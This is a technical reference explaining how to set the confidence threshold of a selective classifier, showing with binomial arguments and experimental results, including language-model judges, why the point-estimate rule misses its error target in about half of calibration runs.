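# Setting the Threshold of a Selective Classifier: Point Estimates, Hypothesis Tests and How Often the Error Guarantee Holds

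## Selective classifiers and the threshold that has to be chosen

A selective classifier gives each case a confidence score. It answers when the score is at least some threshold and otherwise abstains, leaving the case to a person or a more expensive system. Abstaining on doubtful cases usually lowers the error rate on the rest, so a user with a target error rate can accept more unanswered cases in exchange for greater accuracy. People usually choose the threshold by trying out several on a sample of cases whose right answers are known, but a threshold can meet the target on that sample and miss it on later cases.

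The running example comes from *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), which studies language models as judges. The model reads a question and two candidate answers and picks the answer it predicts people would prefer. Using human annotators would be impractical with a million such pairs to judge. The model is right when its pick matches the choice of most human annotators, and it can abstain when unsure.

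Write x for a case (the question with its two answers), y for the answer people prefer, f(x) for the model's pick and c(x) for its confidence, a number between 0 and 1. A common choice for c(x) is the probability the model assigns to its own pick. With a threshold λ, the selective classifier works like this:

output f(x) if c(x) ≥ λ; abstain if c(x) < λ.

Coverage is the share of cases the classifier answers, P(c(x) ≥ λ). Selective risk is the true error rate among those answered cases:

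R(λ) = P(f(x) ≠ y | c(x) ≥ λ) = P(f(x) ≠ y and c(x) ≥ λ) / P(c(x) ≥ λ).

"True" here means over the whole population the cases come from, so nobody observes R(λ) directly. The error rate counts only answered cases, so a model that answers 500 of 1,000 cases and gets 40 wrong has an error rate of 8%, not 4%.

The target risk, α, is the highest selective risk the user accepts. In the running example, α = 0.10, so the model may disagree with people on at most 10% of the cases it judges. A given model can't meet some targets, because even its most confident judgments are wrong too often.

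### From cheque readers to neural networks

The idea goes back to machines for reading cheques. Chow worked at the Burroughs Corporation on recognising numerals printed in magnetic ink, some of which were ambiguous because of bad printing. *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957) gave the machine the option of rejecting characters. The machine computes the probability of each possible character given the signal, accepts the most probable one if its probability reaches a fixed threshold, and rejects otherwise. Chow proved that no other rule with the same rejection rate makes fewer errors. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derived the system's error rate directly from its rejection rates. If the probabilities are correct, a character accepted at probability p is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the error rate can be calculated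 without labelled answers by counting how often each level of confidence occurs.

That depends on having the right probabilities. In *Application of Optimum Error-Reject Functions*, Fukunaga and Kessell (1972) simulated a system that estimated them from data, using two classes of normally distributed signals. The error rate they computed from the estimated probabilities was far below the system's actual error rate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule also no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate.

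El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name "selective classification" and organised the subject around the trade-off between risk and coverage. In their framing, the user sets an error limit, say 2%, and the learner looks for the largest coverage that stays within it with high probability. Their theorems cover the noise-free case, where some rule in the allowed family labels every case correctly. Preference judgments are not noise-free, because people disagree with each other. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, took a trained network as given and used labelled data to choose only the threshold. They preferred an error limit to the older approach of assigning a cost to each error and each abstention, because in many applications nobody can say what those costs are. Their example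 is an autopilot handing control back to the driver.

### The trade of risk against coverage in ten cases

Suppose people have judged ten comparisons. The table lists these invented cases from the model's highest confidence score to its lowest. Each row sets λ to that row's score, so the classifier answers that case and all the cases above it. The empirical risk R̂(λ) is the share of answered cases in the sample where the model disagrees with the human judgment.

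| Confidence, used as λ | Model's pick against people's | Cases answered | Disagreements among them | R̂(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | agrees | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 | agrees | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.93 | agrees | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.90 | disagrees | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.86 | agrees | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.81 | agrees | 6 | 1 | 16.7% |
| 0.77 | agrees | 7 | 1 | 14.3% |
| 0.70 | agrees | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 0.64 | disagrees | 9 | 2 | 22.2% |
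| 0.55 | disagrees | 10 | 3 | 30% |

From the top of the table to the bottom, coverage in the sample rises from 10% to 100%. The empirical risk rises from 0% to 30%, but it jumps at the first disagreement, falls over the next four rows as agreements dilute it, and rises again at the end.

The point-estimate rule picks the smallest λ with R̂(λ) ≤ α, with no allowance for sampling error. It picks the smallest because a lower threshold lets the classifier answer more cases. With α = 0.10, the rule chooses λ = 0.93 from the table, and the classifier answers three cases in ten. If the annotators had agreed with the model on the one comparison scored 0.90, the first eight rows would contain no disagreements, and the rule would choose λ = 0.70. That change to a single label would raise coverage from 30% to 80%.

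Larger samples give smoother curves. Geifman and El-Yaniv used a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes and errs on about 6.5% of them when it answers every time. With a target of 5% it answered 96.0% of the test images, with 2% it answered 84.7%, and with 1% it answered 78.6%. (Their thresholds do include an allowance for sampling error.)

### Two things called calibration

The word "calibration" has two meanings in this literature, and both turn up in work on thresholds.

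In the older sense, calibration is a property of scores. A model is perfectly calibrated if, among cases with confidence t, a fraction t of its answers are right: P(f(x) = y | c(x) = t) = t for every t. When such a model reports 0.80, it agrees with people 80% of the time. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) points out that a predictor that always reports the overall average is calibrated but not much use. For example, a judge that agrees with people on 78% of comparisons and reports 0.78 every time is calibrated, but with any threshold on its score it would answer either every comparison or none.

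In the other sense, to calibrate is to choose a threshold on held-out labelled cases. "Calibration set" and "calibration run" always have this meaning below. The scores don't have to be probabilities, and Geifman and El-Yaniv need them only to rank cases. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, make the related point that adjusting the scores without changing their order doesn't change which cases are accepted at any given coverage. If every score in the table is cubed, for instance, the three most confident cases stay the same, and the point-estimate rule still selects them, at a threshold of about 0.80 (0.93 cubed). With a threshold fixed in advance at 0.90, however, the classifier would answer four of the original cases but only one of the cubed ones.

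Fixing the threshold in advance has the advantage of needing no labels. If the user wants at most 10% errors, they can set λ = 1 − α = 0.90. With perfectly calibrated scores, this keeps the selective risk within the target, because every answered case has at most a 0.10 chance of error, so the average over answered cases can't be higher.

The bound applies to the population, so a particular batch can exceed it. If 100 answered cases all have a calibrated score of exactly 0.90, more than ten of them will be errors about 42% of the time. The bound also may not hold for each kind of question, since overconfidence on one topic and underconfidence on another can cancel out at every score. Setting λ = 0.90 can also answer fewer cases than the 10% target allows. If calibrated scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, selective risk is (1 − λ)/2, so λ = 0.80 already meets the target with 40% coverage,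 while λ = 0.90 answers only 20% of cases. The user also needs labels to check whether the scores are calibrated.

If the scores are overconfident, even the population bound fails. Expected calibration error, the standard measure of miscalibration, is computed by grouping cases by score and averaging the gap between each group's mean score and its share of right answers. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat answers, Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on 72.4% of comparisons and had a calibration error of 0.217 when its confidence was the probability it gave its pick. The much smaller Mistral-7B agreed on 61.8% and had a calibration error of 0.374. The models were mostly overconfident, and asking them to state their confidence in words improved calibration little or made it worse.

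Jung and colleagues also tried setting λ = 1 − α directly, with GPT-4-turbo as the judge and 1,000 random splits of each dataset. For comparisons of summaries, the judge's agreement with people on the cases it answered met the 90% target in 42.0% of splits. For comparisons of chat answers, it met the 85% target in 0.1% of splits. The chat figure is so low because the judge agreed with people on only 78.5% of all the chat comparisons and, at this threshold, answered 95.2% of them. Even if it had disagreed with people on every comparison it skipped, its agreement on the rest would have been only about 82.5%.

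### Drawing a calibration set

So the threshold has to be chosen using labelled data. The calibration set is a labelled sample used only for this, and Jung and colleagues used one of 500 comparisons in each of the two experiments just described. It has to be separate from the training data, because a model tends to look better than it is on the data it was trained on.

It also has to resemble the cases to come. The usual assumption is independent sampling, meaning that every case comes from the same population and no draw affects any other. Twenty comparisons built from a single question would break this assumption, because a model that misreads the question may get many of them wrong. Exchangeability is a slightly weaker assumption, that every ordering of the cases is equally probable (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025, *Classification with Reject Option*). Cards dealt from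 a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, since each card dealt changes what is left.

Independence makes the sampling error calculable. Fix λ before looking at any labels, and suppose n calibration cases reach it. Each is an error with probability R(λ), independently of the others, so the number of errors K follows the binomial distribution, the same one that governs the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Writing R for R(λ):

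P(K = k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] · Rᵏ(1 − R)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

If n = 100 and the true risk is 10%, the sample contains exactly ten errors only 13% of the time. About 94% of samples contain between 5 and 15 errors, so an empirical risk of 6% or 14% is not unusual.

This happens at every candidate threshold, so the point where R̂(λ) crosses the target also varies. Two users with the same model, α and rule will therefore get different thresholds if they label different samples. A calibration run consists of drawing one calibration set and using it to choose a threshold, written λ̂. Both λ̂ and the resulting selective risk R(λ̂) vary from run to run, but in practice the user sees only one run.

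The error level, δ, is the highest acceptable probability that a calibration run yields a threshold with selective risk (the error rate among answered inputs) above α. Jung and colleagues set δ to 0.1, and Geifman and El-Yaniv set it to 0.001.

A high-probability guarantee means that P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ, where the probability is over draws of the calibration set. If many users each labelled their own sample, with α and δ both at 0.10, at least nine in ten would in the long run get a threshold whose true disagreement rate is 10% or less. The guarantee does not limit how far the rate can exceed 10% for the remaining users. A tested rule is meant to provide this guarantee by choosing the smallest λ that a statistical procedure certifies. Experiments check the guarantee by measuring its success rate, the share of runs in which the error rate of the answered cases meets the target.

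Under an average guarantee, the error rate meets the target when averaged over calibration runs and new cases. Some procedures achieve this assuming only exchangeability, but a single run may still exceed the target. If the target were 10%, and half of all runs gave a selective risk of 8% and the other half 12%, at equal coverage, the average would meet the target but half of the users would be over it.

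## Why the point-estimate rule misses its target in about half of runs

The point-estimate rule chooses the threshold

λ̂ = min{λ : R̂(λ) ≤ α}.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, studies this rule for selective classification, and Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, call it common in practice. They add that missing the target contradicts no theorem, because the rule was never guaranteed to meet it. The harm comes from people mistaking R̂(λ̂) ≤ α for a guarantee.

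A short argument about a single threshold shows why misses are so frequent. (The derivation and its worked numbers are this reference's own. The facts about the binomial distribution are standard.)

### The argument at one threshold

Let λ* be the threshold where the true risk equals the target, so R(λ*) = α. Suppose the true risk rises as the threshold falls, so every threshold below λ* has a risk above α. People hope for this from a confidence score, since less confident answers should be wrong more often, but real scores can break the assumption. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava, 2024) proves a version of this assumption for ideal classifiers, showing that the lowest achievable selective risk never goes up as the classifier abstains more.

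Every calibration set has some empirical risk R̂(λ*) at λ*, although the user can't compute it because λ* is unknown. If R̂(λ*) ≤ α, then λ* passes. The rule takes the smallest threshold that passes, so it takes either λ* or a lower one. Every lower threshold has a true risk above α, so the run misses the target unless the rule takes λ* exactly.

How often does that happen? The population fixes λ*, so the search for a threshold has no influence on it. The number of errors K among the N calibration cases that reach λ* therefore follows the binomial distribution described earlier, here with error probability α and written Bin(N, α), and

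P(R̂(λ*) ≤ α) = P(K ≤ αN).

The expected number of errors is αN, and the run misses its target whenever the sample contains that many or fewer, which happens about half the time. With N = 200 and α = 0.10, the expected number is 20, and the probability of 20 or fewer errors is 55.9%.

When αN is a whole number, the probability is above one half and less than 1/2 + √(N / (2πk(N − k))), where k = αN. The lower bound follows from a lemma in *A lower bound on the probability that a binomial random variable is exceeding its mean* (2016), applied to the number of correct answers. The upper bound comes from an inequality in *An Elementary Analysis of the Probability That a Binomial Random Variable Exceeds Its Expectation* (2017). For α = 0.10, the upper bound is 59.4% at N = 200 and 53.0% at N = 2,000.

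When αN is not whole, the probability can fall below one half. For example, with N = 209, the expected number of errors is 20.9, and 20 or fewer occur 48% of the time. But N varies from run to run, and the probability averages about 52% over N = 200 to 209. Small samples don't fix this either. Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Tight Lower Bound on the Probability of a Binomial Exceeding its Expectation*, proved that a binomial count is at or below its mean with probability above one quarter, provided the chance of an error is below 1 − 1/N. For α = 0.10, the lowest probability is 39%, at N = 9.

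### The running sum

A picture makes it easier to see what the rule does with the rest of the sample. Sort the calibration cases by confidence, highest first. Start a running sum at zero, and for each case add (error − α), where "error" is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With α = 0.10, each right answer lowers the sum by 0.1 and each wrong answer raises it by 0.9. After j cases the sum is

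S(j) = (errors among the first j cases) − αj.

The empirical risk of the first j cases is at most α exactly when S(j) ≤ 0, so the rule chooses the last j for which S(j) ≤ 0. Angelopoulos's proofs use the same sum with the sign reversed. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) uses the population version, in which a classifier exceeds the limit when (1 − α) times its rate of wrong decisions is greater than α times its rate of right ones.

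For the ten comparisons in the earlier table, the sum goes −0.1, −0.2, −0.3, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 1.1, 2.0. The third value is the last that isn't positive, so the threshold is 0.93.

A larger example reuses the calibrated scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, where R(λ) = (1 − λ)/2. With α = 0.10, λ* is 0.80. In a calibration set of 500, about 200 cases score 0.80 or higher. On average, the sum after j cases is j²/2000 − j/10. It falls to −5 at the 100th case because the most confident answers are wrong less than 10% of the time. It then rises to zero at the 200th case and 15 at the 300th.

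In an actual sample, the sum varies around this average path. At λ* it has a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4.2 errors. If the first 200 cases contain 24 errors, the sum usually crosses zero for the last time well before the 200th case, and the rule sets a stricter threshold than necessary. If they contain 16, the sum is still at −4, and the rule keeps accepting less confident cases until the sum rises to zero. The true risk at the resulting threshold is about 12%.

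The user can't tell from the empirical risk that the rule has missed its target. Unless the rule accepts the whole sample, the first case it leaves out must be an error, since a right answer would have lowered the sum further. That error adds 0.9 and takes the sum above zero, so the sum at the chosen point is between −0.9 and 0. With 200 cases accepted, the empirical risk is therefore between 9.55% and 10%, whether the true risk is 8% or 12%.

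The sum can also be positive at λ* and return to zero later. These late returns can only add misses, so P(K ≤ αN) is a lower bound on the miss rate. In this example, they add at most 1.6 percentage points to the 55.9%. Beyond λ*, at least 20% of cases are errors, and the sum rises by at least 0.1 per case on average. If the sum is +1 after 200 cases, the probability that it returns to zero is at most 16%. If it is +2, the probability is at most 2.5%.

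(One detail pulls the other way. If λ has to be one of the scores in the sample, as in the earlier table, the rule can stop at the last case above λ* and just meet the target. Here that removes about 1.5 points, so the total stays near 56%.)

### More labels shrink the excess but not its frequency

The table gives the same calculation for other sample sizes, all with α = 0.10. N is the number of calibration cases that score at least λ*, so the full calibration set is larger. The last column is for a user who wants at most 10% errors but runs the rule with a target of 8%.

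| N | Chance that the sample passes at λ* | Standard deviation of R̂(λ*) | Same chance with the target cut to 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62% | 4.2 points | 43% |
| 200 | 56% | 2.1 points | 21% |
| 2,000 | 52% | 0.7 points | 0.1% |
| 20,000 | 51% | 0.2 points | practically 0% |

The standard deviation is √(α(1 − α)/N). To a first approximation, this is also the typical distance between α and the true risk at the chosen threshold, because when the sample has fewer errors than expected, the rule picks a threshold whose true risk exceeds α by the same amount. Going from 200 labeled cases to 2,000 cuts the typical excess over the 10% target by about two-thirds, but the share of runs that exceed it only falls from 56% to 52%.

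Missing the target is more worrying when there are few accepted cases. A user with 20,000 accepted cases who misses the target will usually miss it by a few tenths of a percentage point, and may not care. With 50 accepted cases, a true error rate of 14% or more is quite possible.

Conformal prediction, a related method, outputs a set of possible answers that should contain the right one with probability 1 − α. It uses n calibration cases to decide how large the sets must be, so the true probability also varies with the calibration sample. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), when there are no tied scores this probability follows a Beta distribution (a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1) with mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2). For n = 200 and α = 0.10, the standard deviation is again 2.1 percentage points.

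*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) stresses that the usual conformal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, and that the lower tail determines how often a user draws a bad calibration sample. With n = 199 and α = 0.10, the true coverage probability is below 90% in about 47% of runs. This is consistent with the guarantee, which requires only that coverage average at least 90% across runs.

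### The same failure in Neyman-Pearson classification

Neyman-Pearson classification deals with problems where one kind of error matters much more than the other. For example, telling a cancer patient that they are healthy is worse than sending a healthy person for more tests. Suppose a classifier scores each person and declares them healthy if the score exceeds a cut-off. The clinic wants at most a share α of cancer patients to be declared healthy.

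Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, examined the obvious way to do this, which is to set the cut-off as low as possible while at most a share α of the cancer patients in the sample exceed it. This is the point-estimate rule applied to a different kind of error. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, call tuning the sample error in this way "very tempting".

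Here the miss rate has an exact formula. Take n cancer patients who played no part in training the classifier, sort their scores from lowest to highest, and put the cut-off at the kth score. Tong, Feng and Li proved that the probability of a true error rate above α is at most

v(k) = Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ [n! / (j!(n − j)!)] · (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ,

with equality when the scores are continuous.

Let q be the score that exactly a share α of all cancer patients exceed. The true error rate is above α only if the cut-off lies below q. Since the cut-off is the kth score, this means at least k of the n sampled scores lie below q. Each score does so with probability 1 − α, independently of the others, so v(k) is the binomial probability that k or more do.

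The point-estimate rule leaves αn of the sampled patients above the cut-off, so k = (1 − α)n. At least k scores lie below q exactly when at most αn lie above it. This has probability P(Bin(n, α) ≤ αn), the same expression as for selective risk at λ*. With n = 500 and α = 0.05, the probability is 55%.

Tong, Feng and Li also tested the rule on 1,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 points each. They drew the scores for both classes from normal distributions with known means, so they could calculate the true error rate of every cut-off the rule chose. Only about half of the cut-offs met the 5% limit.

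They then tried five-fold cross-validation, a standard guard against over-optimistic error estimates. They split the sampled cases of the important class into five parts, measured the error rate in each, and chose the smallest cut-off whose average error rate was at most 5%. Again, only about half of the runs met the limit. With five equal parts, the average of the five error rates equals the error rate of the whole sample, so cross-validation picks the same cut-off as the point-estimate rule. Cross-validation can correct for a model that has memorised its training data, but nothing in this simulation needed training, and cross-validation doesn't add any labels.

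In a further simulation, the researchers took candidate cut-offs from one data set, measured each one's error rate on a second, and picked the first with a measured rate at or below the 5% limit. About 30% of the chosen classifiers had a true error rate above that limit, still six times the 5% miss rate they were prepared to accept. Their solution is to choose the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ.

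The error rate in the cancer example is divided by the number of cancer patients in the sample, which is the same at every cut-off. Lowering the cut-off can only add errors, so the sample error rate passes α once, and v(k) gives the miss rate exactly. Selective risk is divided by the number of answered cases, which grows as the threshold falls. The empirical risk can therefore fall as well as rise, as it did in the earlier table, and can pass α several times. Because the rule takes the last of these crossings, the binomial probability is only a lower limit here.

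In protein identification, too, the number of accepted results depends on the cut-off. Software matches each measured spectrum to a peptide (a fragment of a protein), ranks the matches by score, and reports those above a cut-off that should keep the share of wrong matches under a limit. In Luo, Ebadi and colleagues (2020), *Competition-based control of the false discovery proportion*, the share of wrong matches averaged 4.7% over 900 runs with a 5% limit, but it was well above 5% in some runs. Ebadi, Luo and colleagues (2023) write in *Bounding the FDP in competition-based control of the FDR* that keeping the average share of wrong matches at α is very similar to keeping the share in a single list below α with 50% confidence. The first controls the mean and the second the median, and these are usually close.

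### Where one half is the wrong number

The argument assumed that some threshold λ* has a risk of exactly α, with riskier thresholds below it. No such threshold exists if the classifier's error rate is under α when it answers everything and risk rises as the threshold falls. Every threshold then meets the target, so the rule is safe. In one of Zhou and Wang's synthetic experiments, the overall error rate was 10% and the limit was 20%. Using the rule, the classifier answered 99.4% of cases on average, and its error rate never exceeded the limit in 100 runs.

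When the overall error rate and the limit were both 10%, they counted misses in 9% of runs. No threshold in that set-up has a true risk above 10%, so these misses must come from chance variation in the test samples of 5,000 cases. If the overall error rate is slightly above the limit, say 11%, the rule can miss often, but never by more than one percentage point.

The rule does much worse in the opposite case, where the score carries no information and the model is wrong 30% of the time at every level of confidence. No threshold meets a 10% target, so the only safe choice is to answer nothing. But the most confident calibration case is right with probability 0.7. When it is, the empirical risk at its score is 0%, so at least one threshold passes and the rule chooses one. The rule therefore misses in at least 70% of runs, by 20 percentage points each time, and a larger calibration set doesn't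 help. The damage is limited because the classifier then usually answers only a small share of cases, those with the highest scores.

He, Fu and colleagues (2015) used this situation in *A theoretical foundation of the target-decoy search strategy for false discovery rate* to prove that a common rule in protein identification fails. Laboratories add made-up sequences, called decoys, to the database. A wrong match is equally likely to land on a real sequence or a decoy, so the number of decoy matches estimates the number of wrong matches to real sequences. The rule takes the lowest cut-off at which the number of decoy matches divided by the number of matches to real sequences is at most α.

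Suppose that every match is wrong, perhaps because someone loaded the wrong database. Half the time, the top-scoring match is to a real sequence. The estimated error rate is then 0/1, and the laboratory reports at least one match, all of them wrong. The average share of wrong matches is therefore at least 50%, although the limit is 1%. He et al. showed that adding one to the decoy count keeps the average within the limit for peptides. With a 1% limit, the laboratory then needs at least 100 matches to real sequences before it can report any.

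Some of Zhou and Wang's detectors of faulty machine sounds come close to this situation. With a 20% limit, two of them answered only 2% to 3% of cases on average under the point-estimate rule. They still exceeded the limit in 58% and 68% of data splits.

A risk curve that stays just above α for a long stretch also raises the miss rate. Suppose N = 200 cases score at least λ*, and every case below λ* has an 11% chance of being wrong. Past λ* the running sum climbs by only 0.01 per case on average, so it often drifts back to zero. It has about an 81% chance of returning from +1 and about a 34% chance from +5, if enough cases remain. The miss rate can then reach about 78%, compared with 56% for the probability at λ* alone. These misses are small because the true risk never exceeds 11%. Angelopoulos considers the limiting case, where every prediction has an error chance of exactly α. No threshold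 can then exceed the target, but the chosen threshold may vary widely between samples.

Coarse scores can make the rule work better. A language model that states its confidence in words may only ever give a few values, such as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Suppose the target is 10%, and the true risk is 6% with the threshold at 0.9 and 14% with it at 0.8. No λ* exists, because the risk jumps past the target. The rule misses only if the observed error rate among cases scoring at least 0.8 is 10% or less. With 200 such cases, that happens about 6% of the time, and with 2,000 it practically never does. More labels make misses much rarer here because the true risk at 0.8 is well above the target. If it were 10.2%, the rule would miss 52% of the time with 200 cases and still 40% of the time with 2,000.

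When cases have the same score, the classifier answers all of them or none, whatever the threshold. The running sum is therefore usable only at the end of each group of tied scores, because stopping partway through a group gives an error rate for a set of cases that no threshold can select.

A common precaution is to aim for a lower error rate than required, for instance 8% when the limit is 10%. The last column of the table shows the resulting miss rates. With 50 cases above λ*, the miss rate is still 43%, and with 200 it is about 21%. With 2,000 it drops to 0.1%, but this is probably far more safety than the user wanted, and with the evenly spread scores it cuts coverage from 40% to about 32%. Zhou and Wang tried another precaution, computing a separate threshold for each group of calibration cases and using the strictest. With point estimates, this still exceeded the limit in 20% to 23%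 of runs in an experiment where the test cases came from new groups.

An arbitrary margin makes misses rarer, but the user can't tell how rare without working out the binomial probabilities. Keeping the chance of passing at λ* to 10% requires a margin of about 3 percentage points with 200 cases and 0.9 percentage points with 2,000.

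## How often the point-estimate rule has missed its target in experiments

According to the derivation, the point-estimate rule should miss a binding target in roughly half of all calibration runs. Two groups have measured how often it misses over many runs. One used language models as judges, and the other used synthetic scores and detectors of faulty machines and fake images. A third group compared rules across many models and datasets, with a single run for each.

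### Language models judging summaries and chat answers

The most detailed figures for language models come from the judging experiment in the running example, which Jung and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They used three datasets of comparisons. TL;DR contains pairs of summaries of online posts, with several human judgments per pair. ChatArena contains 5,200 pairs of chatbot answers to real users' questions, with one judgment per pair. Auto-J is a smaller benchmark built for testing judges, in which people could also call a pair a tie.

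As in their test of λ = 1 − α, the researchers made 1,000 random splits of each dataset, with 500 labelled pairs for calibration (392 for Auto-J) and the rest for testing. They counted a run as a success if the judge agreed with people on at least a fraction 1 − α of the test pairs it answered.

The researchers applied the point-estimate rule separately to three judges, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, and compared it with a tested rule on a cascade of the same models. Each pair goes first to Mistral-7B, which answers if its confidence reaches its threshold. Otherwise the pair goes to GPT-3.5-turbo and then, if necessary, to GPT-4-turbo. If no model reaches its threshold, the cascade abstains. The error level for the whole cascade was δ = 0.1, which the researchers split equally among the three thresholds, about 0.033 each, because any of them could be wrong.

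The table shows the guarantee success rate, with coverage in brackets.

| Dataset and target agreement | Point estimate, Mistral-7B | Point estimate, GPT-3.5-turbo | Point estimate, GPT-4-turbo | Tested cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 90% | 54.7% (5.6%) | 79.0% (9.4%) | 47.5% (57.7%) | 90.8% (55.7%) |
| ChatArena, 85% | 0.0% (0.0%) | 57.2% (40.5%) | 54.4% (60.9%) | 91.0% (63.2%) |
| Auto-J, 80% | 54.3% (12.1%) | 52.1% (27.9%) | 56.5% (42.9%) | 90.2% (42.6%) |

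Seven of the nine point-estimate figures lie between 47.5% and 57.2%. On every dataset, GPT-4-turbo had to abstain on some pairs to meet the target. Without abstaining, it agreed with people on about 79% of the TL;DR and ChatArena pairs and on 63.2% of the Auto-J pairs.

Most of the seven are a little above one half, while the derivation puts success slightly below it. That isn't very surprising. The derivation assumed that risk rises smoothly as the threshold falls, and a real dataset has steps and bumps in its risk curve that stay the same in all 1,000 splits. (The wording of the rule also differs between versions of the paper. One version requires an empirical risk below α and another allows it to equal α, but this matters only when the sample lands exactly on the target.)

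### The two figures far from one half

Jung and colleagues don't discuss the 0.0% for Mistral-7B on ChatArena, but the coverage, also 0.0%, mostly explains it. The rule almost never found a threshold that met the target, so the judge answered almost nothing. A run without answers can't reach 85% agreement, so it apparently counts as a failure, even though it contains no mistakes.

It is still odd that the rule found no threshold, because one set at the score of the most confident calibration case passes whenever the judge got that case right. With 500 calibration cases, even that threshold would let the judge answer about 0.2% of test pairs, which would show up in the table.

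The cascade results make Mistral-7B's low coverage under the point-estimate rule harder to explain. On ChatArena, Mistral-7B gave 23.7% of the cascade's answers, which is 15% of all pairs, at a threshold that had passed a statistical test. Any threshold that passes the test also passes the point-estimate rule, because passing the test requires an empirical risk well below α. If the confidence scores were the same, the point-estimate rule should have let Mistral-7B answer at least 15% of pairs. The same mismatch appears on TL;DR, where Mistral-7B answered about 16% of all pairs within the cascade and 5.6% under the point-estimate rule, and on Auto-J, where the figures are 21% and 12.1%.

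The most likely explanation is that the two rules used different confidence scores. This is an inference from the tables, since the paper doesn't specify the score for the point-estimate rows. The cascade uses a method called Simulated Annotators, which shows the model examples of one annotator's past judgments, repeats this for up to five annotators, and averages the resulting probabilities. The point-estimate rows may use the plain probability the model gives its pick.

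Mistral-7B's plain probabilities are poor enough to produce a coverage of zero. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, its right judgments scored higher than its wrong ones only 45.7% of the time, slightly worse than chance. If it was overconfident throughout, its 61.8% agreement and calibration error of 0.374 imply an average probability of about 0.99, so many scores must be close to 1. If the highest scores were tied and far more than 15% of those judgments were wrong, the whole group would miss the error target.

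On ChatArena, the tested cascade answered 63.2% of pairs, against 60.9% for GPT-4-turbo under the point-estimate rule. The cascade also had three judges and probably a better score, so these figures don't isolate the effect of testing on coverage. A fair comparison would apply both rules to one judge with one score. The success rates are easier to compare, because the argument that the point-estimate rule has a success rate of one half holds for any score whose risk crosses the target smoothly.

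The other outlier is GPT-3.5-turbo on TL;DR, which met the target in 79.0% of runs while answering 9.4% of pairs. With 1,000 runs, the uncertainty is only about three percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the result. Low coverage alone can't explain it either, because Mistral-7B answered even fewer TL;DR pairs and met the target in 54.7% of runs.

A jump in the risk curve could explain GPT-3.5-turbo's success rate. Suppose the judge meets the 10% limit at one threshold, and the next usable threshold has a true risk of 15% with 50 calibration cases above it. The rule chooses the riskier threshold only if at most five of those 50 are errors, which happens 22% of the time. That would give a success rate of about 78%. Checking this requires the risk curve, which the paper doesn't include for this judge. Jung and colleagues say only that no baseline achieved a meaningful success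 rate without giving up a lot of coverage.

### How much depends on the judges

The judge models date from 2023 and 2024, so the coverage figures are out of date. A current model would probably agree with people more often and could answer more pairs at the same target, up to the limit set by disagreement among people.

Success rates depend much less on the quality of the judge. On ChatArena with an 80% target, when Jung and colleagues replaced GPT-4-turbo with the weaker Mixtral-8×7B in the cascade, coverage fell from 77.6% to 68.3%, but the success rate went from 90.5% to 90.8%. Under the point-estimate rule, GPT-4-turbo's success rate was also no higher than those of the weaker models. A better judge lowers λ*, but the argument for a success rate of one half still applies at the lower threshold.

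The tested cascade doesn't always do this well. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) reran it with newer judges and found success rates from 37.0% to 90.8%, for reasons related to the ordering of the confidence scores.

### Synthetic scores and signal detectors

Zhou and Wang ran a cleaner test on simulated data. They fixed the overall share of errors at 10%, 30% or 50% and drew each case's score from a normal distribution, with the means for errors and right answers 1.5 standard deviations apart. They did 100 runs for each combination of error share and target, each with 200 calibration cases and 5,000 test cases.

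The experiments compared the point-estimate rule with three rules that accept a threshold only when an upper confidence bound on its risk is no higher than the target. The bounds were Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any losses between 0 and 1; the Clopper–Pearson bound, computed from the exact binomial distribution; and a newer bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, based on a betting argument. All three rules used δ = 0.1, divided among the 200 candidate thresholds.

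| Overall error rate | Target risk | Point estimate: misses | Point estimate: coverage | Hoeffding: coverage | Clopper–Pearson: coverage | Betting bound: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 49% | 84.7% | 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 98.2% | 0% | 54.5% | 49.4% |
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 99.4% | 76.2% | 98.7% | 96.9% |
| 30% | 5% | 73% | 40.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 10% | 63% | 59.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
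| 30% | 20% | 59% | 83.1% | 0% | 48.1% | 43.6% |
| 50% | 5% | 70% | 16.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 58% | 26.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 54% | 45.4% | 0% | 4.3% | 2.6% |

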